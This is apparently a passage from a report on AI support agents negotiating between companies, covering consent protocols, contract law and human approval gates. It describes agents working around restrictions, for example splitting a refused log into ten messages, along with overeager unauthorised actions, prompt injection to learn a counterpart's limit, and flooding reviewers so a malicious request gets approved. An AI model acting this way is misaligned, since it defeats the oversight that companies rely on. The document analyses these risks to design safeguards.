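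The site tianpan.co proposes that, when either limit is reached, the agent record the escalation in the shared task so that both companies bring in a person. Salesforce suggests a joint request that presents both sides' views, so those people wouldn't have to read the whole exchange. Neither reports testing its proposal. A note in the shared task also won't alert anyone at Acme unless Acme has connected the task to its on-call system, which the vendor can't force it to do without a contract.

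### Consent to an exact text

Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Collaboration Contracts for Cross-Organizational Industrial Agents*, propose software that keeps what agents say separate from what companies owe. They designed it for manufacturers, suppliers and carriers, but it fits a support case well. An agent's "accept" creates no obligation. Only the companies' own approval systems can confirm an agreement, and the software applies three rules:

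- A confirmation covers one exact text. It includes a hash, a code calculated from the terms much as Git identifies a version, so changing "Friday" to "Monday" cancels the earlier confirmation.
- The old terms stay in force until every company whose consent is necessary has confirmed the new ones. The software works out which companies those are, so an agent can't leave one off the list.
- An amendment must deal with every outstanding obligation, including those that depend on something that hasn't happened yet.

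Let *C*ᵥ be the current agreement, *K* its outstanding obligations, and μ a list that states what will happen to each of them. The next version, *C*ᵥ₊₁, takes effect only if

*C*ᵥ is still current, *C*ᵥ₊₁ is valid, μ covers all of *K*, and every required confirmation matches *h*(*C*ᵥ₊₁, μ),

where *h* is the hash. The companies therefore confirm the new terms and the treatment of the old obligations together.

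Suppose both companies have approved a plan. The vendor will release the new version by Friday, Acme will test it within two days, and the vendor will credit $400 if the test succeeds. On Thursday the vendor's agent proposes moving the release to the following Wednesday and mentions nothing else. If Acme agrees, the vendor might later argue that the new plan replaced the old one and contains no credit. Under the third rule, the software finds the credit in its ledger and rejects the amendment until the vendor's agent specifies whether the credit continues, changes or ends. Meanwhile, the Friday deadline still applies.

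#### What the tests found

Wang and colleagues tested parts of this design in simulated industrial cases, mostly with one Qwen model. In 50 cases built around omitted obligations, the agents reached the correct final result 37 times (74%) when the software took the list of obligations from the ledger, and 16 times (32%) when the list could come from the proposal itself. In 50 ordinary cases, both versions got 30 right, so the check didn't seem to reduce accuracy there. In a later sample of ten difficult cases, both versions got 9 right, but the sample was too small to say much about the size of the effect.

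Another check kept conditional obligations, such as a credit that depends on a successful test, on the list of obligations that an amendment must cover. Agents got 1 of 50 difficult cases right with this check and 10 of 50 without it. The records were not detailed enough to tell whether the check blocked legitimate steps or the version without it allowed unsafe shortcuts.

All 40 cases in a follow-up, 20 in each version, failed. The agents typically asked the wrong company to confirm a new obligation, and the simulation didn't let them correct the request. Protecting conditional obligations may still be a sound idea, but this implementation gives no evidence that it helps.

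The full design also had no measurable advantage over a version assembled from separate modules. The two got 53 and 54 of 477 cases right, about 11% each. In more than 90% of cases the agents never attempted the action the case was meant to test, and many attempts to put an agreement into effect failed because a confirmation was missing. The software can block a defective agreement, but the agents still have to produce an acceptable one and collect the approvals.

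An agreement can have every confirmation and still set a deadline that can't be met. In a separate demonstration, three agents took an order from first proposal to final payment. The initial agreement took effect at time 64 and required delivery by time 65, although transport took two units of time. The software had checked only that the deadline was in the future. The first goods arrived at 72, and the buyer had to waive the delay. A vendor and a customer could similarly approve a release date that leaves too little time for the vendor's testing.

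The study simulated the companies' approvals, so it didn't measure what happens when a manager takes two days to answer. The rule that old terms stay in force would matter more with a real manager, because the vendor could miss Friday's deadline while waiting for Acme's reply.

Some systems for commerce between agents also enforce the agreements. *SoK* (Mao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes the Agent Commerce Protocol from Virtuals Protocol, in which agents sign a "Proof of Agreement" and the payment goes into escrow. An evaluator agent then decides whether the work meets the terms, and the system releases or returns the money. The vendor's $400 could stay in escrow until Acme's sessions had remained open for a week. But an attacker who controls the evaluator can decide whether the money is released or returned.

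### The law on automated agreements

Contract law has dealt with automated agreements for more than 25 years. Anthropic therefore goes too far, at least for contract law, when it writes in its account of Project Deal that policy and legal frameworks for AI models that transact on people's behalf "simply don't exist yet".

#### American rules on electronic agents

Nearly every American state has adopted the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act (UETA) of 1999. It defines an electronic agent as a program or other automated means that someone uses to start an action or respond to electronic records without a person's review. Under section 14, the electronic agents of two parties can form a contract even if no person read the terms or knew what the agents did.

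The vendor therefore can't avoid the $400 credit just by showing that no employee saw the message. But section 14 doesn't replace the rest of contract law, so a court would still ask whether "we can credit Acme $400" was an offer or only a suggestion, and whether the companies' existing contract allows changes by message. The Act also applies only if both parties have agreed to deal electronically, which a court can infer from their conduct.

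The drafters were mainly thinking of programs that follow preset rules. In their official comments, they anticipated that electronic agents might one day act autonomously, and left courts to interpret the definition accordingly.

Under Section 10, a person who makes a mistake while dealing with a company's program can sometimes undo the result, but this rule doesn't help a company whose own agent makes a mistake. Another rule in the section can help if the companies have agreed on a procedure to detect errors. If only one company follows the procedure, it can avoid the effect of an error that the other would have caught by following it too. This gives both companies a reason to agree on such a procedure before a dispute.

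#### The UNCITRAL model law

The United Nations Commission on International Trade Law, or UNCITRAL, adopted its Model Law on Automated Contracting in 2024. The model law has no force until a country enacts it. Like UETA, it prevents a party from rejecting a contract solely because no person reviewed what an automated system did.

It also sets rules for deciding whose action a system's output is. If the parties have agreed on a procedure, that procedure applies. Otherwise, the action belongs to the person or company that used the system for that purpose. The vendor couldn't blame the developer of its language model for the $400 offer, at least in its dealings with Acme.

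Under a further provision, Acme couldn't rely on an action by the vendor's agent if the vendor could not reasonably have expected it and Acme knew, or should have known, that the vendor didn't expect it. This would probably apply to ten years of free service in return for one bug report, but probably not to a $400 credit on a $9,000 bill, even if the vendor had privately told its agent to stop at $100.

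#### *Moffatt v. Air Canada*

In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a tribunal in British Columbia considered a chatbot's false statement to a customer. Jake Moffatt was booking a flight after his grandmother's death. Air Canada's chatbot told him he could apply for a reduced bereavement fare after buying his ticket, but the airline's policy didn't allow this. When he applied, Air Canada refused.

Air Canada argued that it wasn't responsible for what the chatbot had told Moffatt. The tribunal disagreed and awarded him about C$650 in damages, plus interest and fees. It found that the airline hadn't taken reasonable care to make the chatbot accurate, and that Moffatt had no reason to check one part of the airline's website against another.

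The tribunal decided the case as negligent misrepresentation, not as a contract made by the chatbot, although it is often cited as proof that a chatbot's promises bind its owner. The tribunal's small-claims decisions also don't bind other courts. The ruling is still a warning to any vendor that hopes to disown its support agent's statements.

Its reasoning may not fully apply to Acme, though. We can't expect a grieving passenger to compare web pages, but Acme's agent could read the vendor's whole credit policy in seconds. A court might decide that Acme should have checked the policy.

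#### California's rule on reaching a person

From 1 January 2027, a California law known as AB 1609 will give businesses with more than $500 million in revenue 15 minutes to move a customer from an AI system to a person or book a callback, according to PYMNTS's *California Puts a 15-Minute Clock on AI Customer Service Handoffs* (2026). Each violation can cost up to $5,000.

The rule could help Acme reach someone at a large vendor, but it would do little to resolve deadlock. Many vendors are below the revenue threshold. The rule also puts a person on only one side of the conversation, and two agents stuck in a loop may never ask for a person.

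#### Questions that remain untested

UETA and the model law make it fairly clear that two agents can form a contract. They say much less about how to interpret a conversation between language models. *Moffatt* doesn't fill this gap, because it had a person on one side. Several questions could decide a case like Acme's:

- Does "Accepted" from an agent show that its company intended to be bound, if the agent would have agreed to almost anything?
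- If Acme's agent has read that credits above $100 need a manager's approval, does Acme know this?
- Is a settlement valid if one agent used prompt injection to learn the other's limit?
- If Acme's agent drifts into the vendor's role and the vendor's agent takes advantage of it, does Acme have to live with the result?

Existing doctrines on authority, mistake and fraud offer a starting point for each of these. But they often depend on what someone knew or intended, and it isn't obvious how a court should apply them when the only participants were two programs.

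### What a contract can settle in advance

The vendor and Acme can avoid much of this uncertainty by writing rules for their agents into the contract they already have. tianpan.co recommends an addendum that covers identification, authority, limits on traffic, deadlock and records. Combined with the rules on exact consent and errors, it might provide that:

- each agent identifies itself as an agent and names the company it acts for;
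- a schedule lists what each agent can approve and up to what amount, and anything else it agrees to is only a proposal, even if the message says "accepted";
- a change to the contract takes effect when a named approver at each company has confirmed the same text, and the old terms apply until then;
- every amendment states what happens to each open obligation, including conditional credits;
- an agent's statement about the cause of a fault is not an admission of liability;
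- after a set number of messages or hours, each company provides a person with authority to settle the dispute;
- each company reports an obvious error by either agent within a fixed time, and neither can profit from one it noticed;
- both companies keep the messages and the delegation records for a set period.

Without the provision on admissions, a statement such as "our library probably caused this" could cost the vendor money. The vendor would then have a reason to make its agent evasive, and the fault would take longer to find. Acme still needs the evidence behind the diagnosis, so the provision should protect the agent's opinions without letting the vendor withhold test results.

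The schedule of authority also has to match what the software permits. If the schedule limits the vendor's agent to credits of $100 but the billing system lets the agent issue $400, Acme may receive the $400 before anyone notices, and the companies then have a new dispute about whether Acme must repay the extra $300.

A company can weaken these terms through its own behaviour. Suppose the vendor's agent promises five credits without approval, and the vendor pays all five because each is small. If the vendor then refuses a sixth, Acme can argue that the vendor has given up the approval rule in practice, and American courts sometimes accept such arguments. The vendor would do better to raise the agent's limit formally, or to say with each payment that it is making an exception.

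## Which decisions people must keep

The vendor and Acme can require in their contract that a manager confirm any credit above $100. Confirmation protects the vendor only if the manager sees what the agent proposes, has time to think about it and is willing to refuse. The same conditions apply to anyone who checks a ticket, a log or a patch. No company can afford to pay people to review everything its agents do, so it has to decide where human review is most useful.

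### Gates and other controls

A gate makes an action wait for a person's decision. To count as a gate, a control has to meet four conditions:

- The action can't take effect until the person decides.
- The person can see what the action would do and has the authority to refuse it.
- The approval covers that exact action, so an altered version has to wait again.
- If nobody answers, the action doesn't happen.

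A prompt that approves itself after a minute is therefore not a gate, and neither is one that another agent can answer.

Other controls work at a different time or without a person. The table shows how each would apply to a request to raise Acme's time limit from 30 to 35 seconds.

| Control | What happens to the request |
|---|---|
| Gate | The limit stays at 30 until a named person approves 35 |
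| Monitoring | The limit rises at once, while someone watches the sessions and can reverse the change |
| Later audit | The limit rises at once, and someone reads the record next week |
| Fixed technical limit | The server accepts any value up to 40 and refuses anything higher, whoever asks |

Monitoring may be enough for the time limit, because the vendor can lower it again. It is much less useful once a confidential log has left the company. A fixed limit takes effect before any harm is done, but capping the time limit at 40 doesn't settle whether 35 is enough for Acme's longest documents.

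In CommBank's *Unlocking the agent-to-agent AI opportunity* (2026), Sam Hemphill, an executive at the Australian bank, expects that people will be unable to oversee individual decisions in some exchanges between companies' agents. Hemphill therefore wants a way to stop each such workflow.

### The argument for three gates

Feng's plan for Kernel puts gates on incoming messages that call for risky work, outgoing messages that may be confidential, and merges into Kernel's code. The case for gating only these points has four premises:

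1. Every serious harm passes one of these points.
2. The system can recognise which items need a person.
3. The person can tell a good item from a bad one.
4. Agents don't reach the same result by a route that avoids the gate.

### Harm that passes no gate

If the vendor's agent has permission to change settings, it can raise Acme's time limit between two messages that nobody needed to check. The change is neither a message nor a merge, so approval rules for messages and merges don't cover it. The agent could delete a record the same way.

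It would be better to widen the gate on merges to cover any lasting change to a live system, whether in code or in settings. Feng could reply that such a change usually follows an incoming message that called for database access, so a person has already approved the work. But as *Approve What, Exactly?* (2026) puts it, "approval protects only the effects it is asked about", and someone who lets an agent search the database hasn't agreed to everything the agent might do there.

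Commitments also need human approval. A reply such as "we will credit Acme $400" contains nothing confidential, so the check on outgoing messages would let it through.

Some harm happens before an agent reaches a step that needs human approval. In the Cline case, the danger began when an agent with too many permissions read an issue title. Other harm comes from inaction, as when two agents reach a deadlock and nobody is told. Requiring human approval for certain decisions is plausibly enough only if the company also restricts what its agents can do while reading and sets a timer on open cases.

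Acme runs different risks at the same points, so it needs its own set of gates:

| Point | What the vendor's reviewer decides | What Acme's reviewer decides |
|---|---|---|
| Incoming | Whether a ticket justifies opening the database or running code | Whether a script or patch may run outside the sandbox |
| Outgoing | Whether a reply reveals source code or another customer's data | Whether a log reveals production code or users' data |
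| Lasting change | Whether to alter the product or its settings | Whether to alter the program that uses it |
| Commitment | Whether to promise a credit or a release date | Whether to accept a settlement or a higher bill |

One company's approval can't replace the other's. When Acme's agent sends the vendor a log, Acme's reviewer checks it for secrets, while the vendor's reviewer checks it for an attack.

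### Which items need a person

Feng's plan requires a way to detect that a message is risky or possibly confidential. A company could avoid the need for detection by sending everything to a reviewer, but the workload would be enormous.

Anthropic has published figures for a similar system, the auto mode of its coding agent, Claude Code, in which a second model called a classifier judges the riskier actions. *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes a fast filter that gives a yes-or-no answer and leans towards blocking. If the filter flags an action, the classifier reasons through the case more carefully. The classifier sees the user's messages and the agent's actions, but not the agent's explanations or the material it has read, so the agent's arguments and the text of a hostile document can't sway the decision.

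| Stage | Harmless actions blocked (of 10,000) | Real overeager actions missed (of 52) | Invented data thefts missed (of 1,000) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fast filter alone | 8.5% | 6.6% | 1.8% |
| Both stages | 0.4% | 17% | 5.7% |

In an overeager action, the agent tries to help but goes beyond what the user authorised. With only 52 examples, the true miss rate for both stages could plausibly be between about 9% and 30%.

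In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier had recognized that the action was dangerous but wrongly concluded that the user had agreed to it. For example, a user who says "clean up the PR" hasn't agreed to let the agent overwrite the project's history. Support between companies would probably produce more of these errors. When Acme tells the agent to "find out why our sessions drop", it hasn't said whether the agent may send the vendor a week of logs, and the vendor's request for them doesn't count as Acme's consent.

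People may also disagree about what is risky. In *Oversight Has a Capacity*, Turan (2026) had a language model play three reviewers who judged 125 coding-agent actions, many of them deliberately hard to classify. Their agreement scored 0.52 on a scale where 0 means chance agreement and 1 means perfect agreement. The pragmatic reviewer called 87 actions safe, while the cautious one called 45 safe. Real reviewers might agree more or less than the simulated ones.

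A company can write its own list of actions that always need human approval, without a universal definition of risk. Software can apply many of the entries, such as "any credit above $100", without making a judgment. It will still make mistakes with entries that depend on meaning, such as "any reply that reveals another customer's business".

### How well people review

Users approve 97% of Claude Code's permission prompts, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). An earlier figure was 93%. Neither figure alone is evidence that users are careless, because most of the commands are probably harmless.

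An experiment with 1,053 paid testers gives more direct evidence. Partway through a coding session, the researchers replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it, while auto mode blocked 937 of the same commands (89%). Testers caught about 17% of the commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

Anthropic has an interest in this result because it wants people to use auto mode. The testers also worked in a test environment, where a mistake would have no consequences for them, and an engineer responsible for a live database might look more carefully. Even so, the gap is very large, and the commands were not subtle.

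People did better in the study *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026). The 113 participants, none of whom worked in software, supervised an agent through a simulated day of 18 actions. Seven of these went beyond the assigned tasks, and people who decided on every action blocked 59.6% of the seven. But 12 of the 34 people in this group approved permanently deleting an old timesheet, which nobody had asked the agent to do.

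Another group first set a rule of "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four kinds of action, such as spending money or deleting something. They chose "ask" for 114 of the 140 rules. When asked about unrequested actions, they approved 67%, compared with 40% in the group that decided on every action. Overall, the group with rules blocked only about 40% of the unrequested actions. They saw fewer prompts, 10.9 per person instead of 18, but this didn't make them more careful.

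Yan counted any action the task didn't call for as overreach, even a harmless one. One such action was phoning the airport to confirm a flight. Of the 34 people who decided on every action, 30 allowed the call, and some of them may have done so because they wanted it.

The wording of the prompts may explain part of the difference between the two experiments. Yan's prompts described each action in plain language, with the recipient or the amount. Coding agents often show the raw command instead. A prompt to run `python3 setup.py`, for example, looks routine, but the script can do almost anything. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) found that problems with human review had contributed to the incidents in 105 of 290 reports. In 80 of those reports, users had let the agent act without asking, and in 31 the prompt was uninformative (some reports had both problems).

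A support reviewer should see what a proposed action would do, because "Send 4,000 log lines, including 212 email addresses, to the vendor" is much easier to judge than the command that sends them.

People also seem to engage more when they review a whole plan. Anthropic reports that users reject 39% of the plans that Claude Code presents, compared with 3% of individual requests. Users may reject a plan because it is clumsy, so the higher rate doesn't show that they would catch a dangerous one, but they are at least reading the plans. The maintainers in METR's study, who could read complete patches, were similarly critical.

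#### Tired reviewers and flooded queues

Turan modelled what happens when requests wear a reviewer down. Let *n* be the number of requests the reviewer has already handled, and *C* the number they can handle before tiring. The chance of catching a dangerous request is

*r*(*n*) = max(0.2, 1 − 0.02 × max(0, *n* − *C*)).

If *C* is 25, the reviewer catches everything for the first 25 requests, 60% after 45 requests and 20% after 65. When the system sent every action for review, 57% of the dangerous ones got through. Sending only the riskiest 64% of actions reduced that share to 42%.

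The result follows from a formula that Turan assumed rather than measured. Anthropic's testers did get worse over time, but they started far below the perfect reviewer in Turan's model. Shorter queues also don't guarantee better decisions, as Yan's participants showed.

An attacker can also tire reviewers on purpose. Vendors are particularly exposed because anyone can open a ticket. In Turan's model, 50 harmless requests gave a malicious one a 40% chance of approval if the system sent most routine actions for review. *Approve What, Exactly?* tested a similar attack on a stand-in for a human approver. The attack always succeeded when nothing limited the number of requests, and 45% to 60% of the time when limits applied. A vendor could reduce the risk, but not remove it, by allowing each customer only one pending request and blocking the account's requests after several refusals.

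### Going around the gate

In *Customer support in the age of coding agents*, Feng suspects that agents will learn to avoid steps that need human approval. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) gives some support for this. It described a range of unintended actions, and in most of them Claude couldn't complete a task as given and worked around a restriction instead of stopping, as Fortune's *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) reports.

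Avoiding an approval gate can be acceptable. If Acme's agent replaces a customer's contract with a synthetic document, it avoids the need for approval without disclosing the contract, which is what the gate is meant to protect. Avoidance is a problem when the agent gets the forbidden result in another way. For example, if Acme's manager refuses to send the vendor a full log, the agent might paste the same lines into ten ordinary messages.

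For *Let the Agent Do It?*, Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) interviewed 18 software practitioners and surveyed 115 about such decisions. They recommend that permission systems distinguish rejecting a single action from rejecting a whole approach. Acme's manager could then choose between "don't send this file" and "don't send this information in any form". The second is harder to enforce, because the software has to recognise the information in a new form.

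The most reliable way to address Feng's worry is to build the check into the tool that carries out the action, so that the agent can't act without passing it. This works well for a time limit or a credit, but not for a diagnosis that an agent reaches without looking at the evidence. The vendor can watch for such diagnoses by counting how often its agent opens the database. If this falls from 60% of cases to 30% while more diagnoses turn out to be wrong, the agent may be avoiding the database. Answering requests quickly and not rewarding the agent for closing cases fast would also help.

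### How much review costs

Suppose a vendor has 300 support conversations a day, each with three items to approve, and a reviewer spends two minutes on each item:

300 × 3 × 2 = 1,800 minutes, or 30 hours a day.

That is full-time work for four people. A sandbox can remove many of these requests, because a script that can't reach anything valuable doesn't need individual approval. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) cites an Anthropic figure that sandboxing cut Claude Code's permission prompts by 84%. The same reduction here would leave 144 items, which would take just under five hours to review, though nobody has shown that support work would benefit as much.

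The vendor could also have software select the risky items. If the software catches 80% of the bad ones and reviewers catch 90% of those, the two together stop

0.8 × 0.9 = 72%.

The other 28% get through. If a tenth of harmful actions never reach a gate at all, the share stopped falls to about 65%.

Whether selection is worthwhile depends on what share of the bad items people would catch if they reviewed the whole queue of 900. Selection makes the vendor less safe if they would catch 90%, but if they would catch fewer than 72%, it makes the vendor safer and saves most of the 30 hours.

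The figure of 90% is optimistic compared with how Anthropic's testers performed. Auto mode blocked 89% of the 1,053 dangerous commands itself. If it had only selected commands for the testers to decide on, the combination would have stopped 13%, the 137 commands that both refused. So a company should block an action that nobody should ever approve, rather than ask a person about it.

For the remaining items, the vendor could use a cautious filter and give people more time to review each item it selects. Suppose 9 of the 900 daily items are bad, and that the error rates of Anthropic's fast filter on coding actions also apply to support. The filter would select about 84 items, including more than 93% of the bad ones. One full-time reviewer could spend five minutes on each. If the reviewer caught 90% of the bad items among them, the filter and reviewer together would stop about 84% of all bad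 items.

### What agents may settle

A proposal on tianpan.co divides support decisions into three groups:

| Group | Which matters belong there | Example in Acme's case |
|---|---|---|
| Agents settle | Bounded, reversible and priced | Running the script again in a sandbox, or a $50 credit |
| Agents draft, a person ratifies | Anything that changes the contract, sets a precedent or exceeds a set amount | A $400 credit, or a new release date |
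| Agents hand over | Irreversible, legal or safety-related matters | A suspected theft of Acme's key |

A matter is bounded if the possible harm has a limit, reversible if a company can restore the earlier state without lasting loss, and priced if both sides know what a mistake would cost.

The limit has to cover the total as well as each decision. A vendor that lets its agent give $90 credits could pay out $27,000 in a day if the agent gave one in each of 300 conversations. CommBank gives a similar example, an agent that books 100 flights in two minutes.

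Under the proposal on tianpan.co, only the side that grants something has to ratify it. But both sides usually give something up in a settlement, so Acme also needs a person to review the deal before its agent accepts $400 instead of $900.

Google Cloud's Ben McCormack describes a related scheme in an article by Grannis (2026), *Your agents are leaving the building*. An agent can work as an adviser that only reads, as an assistant that prepares work for a person to approve, or autonomously within set limits. A company could choose the mode by type of decision, so that the same agent runs tests by itself but only drafts an offer of credit.

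#### A security incident

Suppose the vendor's agent notices that three of Acme's dropped sessions came from an address Acme has never used. Someone may have stolen Acme's key. Under the three-way division, the agent must hand this over to a person.

The agent should wait for a manager to decide whether there has been a breach, whom to tell and what to admit. But an attacker in the Okta case tried a stolen token within 30 minutes, and a manager may take longer than that to answer at night. The companies should agree beforehand on what the agent can do while it waits, such as ending the three sessions and preserving their logs. Cancelling the key would stop all of Acme's programs, so someone at Acme should make that decision.

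The agent should also alert people through a contact outside the support ticket, since the thief may be reading it.

#### Data deletion

Acme's agent asks the vendor to delete a month of session recordings because they contain personal data. Deletion is irreversible, so the agents must hand this decision to a person too.

The decision can be easier if the vendor first hides the recordings and erases them 14 days later. The agents could then arrange the hiding, and a person at Acme would approve the erasure. This doesn't suit every request, because a hidden recording still exists and the delay may conflict with a legal duty to delete it promptly. The recordings may also be evidence in the dispute over who caused the fault, so each company has a reason to check before they are erased.

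A simple "Delete?" button would be a weak safeguard, since many of Yan's participants approved an unrequested deletion. The reviewer should see how many recordings will be deleted, which dates they cover and who requested the deletion.

#### A one-line fix to a shared library

The vendor's agent proposes to change the interval between signals from 25 seconds back to 10. This looks like something an agent could settle, because the patch alters one number, the tests pass, and the vendor can easily reverse the change in its repository.

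But the extra signals would come from every customer who installs the new version, and the vendor can't uninstall it for them. The size of a patch is a poor guide to the size of its effect. A person at the vendor should approve the patch, preferably someone who knows why version 4.2 lengthened the interval.

Acme's agent could reasonably make the same change in Acme's own copy of the library and try it in a test environment without asking a person, because a mistake would affect only Acme's tests.

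These cases suggest sorting decisions by their effects, because a label such as "deletion" or "small fix" can cover both trivial and serious actions. They also show that the proposal needs to explain "hand over" in more detail, since an agent that hands over a security incident and then does nothing may let the damage grow.

### When automatic approval is earned

Feng expects some outgoing replies to go without inspection once Kernel trusts them. A long run of human approvals can be misleading evidence that they deserve this trust. Salerno and colleagues warn that repeated approval may reflect fatigue, so software shouldn't treat it as a settled preference.

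Suppose reviewers have checked 299 replies of one kind, such as answers that quote only public documentation, and found nothing wrong. If they catch every bad reply, the vendor can be 95% confident that fewer than 1% of such replies are bad. If they catch only 13.6%, as Anthropic's testers did, the rate could still be more than 7%.

The vendor therefore has to measure its reviewers as well as its agent. It can occasionally plant a draft containing a fake password and count how often reviewers stop it, much as Anthropic swapped the text of a prompt. It should also check what happened after approved replies went out, such as whether a customer reported an error or a later search found a leak.

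The more a mistake costs, the longer the record must be. Suppose a review costs $2 and stops every bad reply, and a bad reply costs $500. Review then saves money if more than 1 reply in 250 is bad. About 750 replies with no bad ones among them would show, with 95% confidence, that the rate is lower than that. At 300 replies a day, the vendor could collect these in three days, though a few weeks would cover a better range of cases.

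If a bad reply costs $50,000, the threshold is 1 in 25,000, and the vendor would need about 75,000 clean replies. That would take 250 days, and the vendor would probably have changed the model by then. A good record can therefore justify automatic approval where mistakes are cheap. Where they are very expensive, the vendor can't realistically build a long enough record, so it needs to either make the mistake impossible, for example by giving the agent access to only one customer's records, or keep requiring human approval.

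Similarly, Anthropic's auto mode never approves sending code or secrets to an outside destination. Users who want to do this must leave auto mode or run the command themselves. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems.

Approval should apply only to the conditions in which the agent earned it. The vendor should return to human review when:

- it changes the model, the agent's instructions or the tools the agent can use;
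- the agent starts to handle a new kind of customer or request;
- someone confirms a leak, an unauthorised change or an attempt to get around a restriction;
- software blocks the agent repeatedly, as when auto mode returns to manual approval after three blocks in a row or twenty in a session.

One leaked password is enough to suspend approval for that whole kind of reply until someone finds the cause. Clumsy wording is not a reason to withdraw approval.

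The vendor also needs to keep checking a random sample of replies. If it reviews 5% of 300 daily replies, it reads 15 a day. If the share of bad replies suddenly rises to 2%, a perfect reviewer would take about three days on average to find one, and roughly 20 bad replies would go out in that time. That delay may be acceptable for wrong links to the documentation, but not for mistakes involving customers' data.
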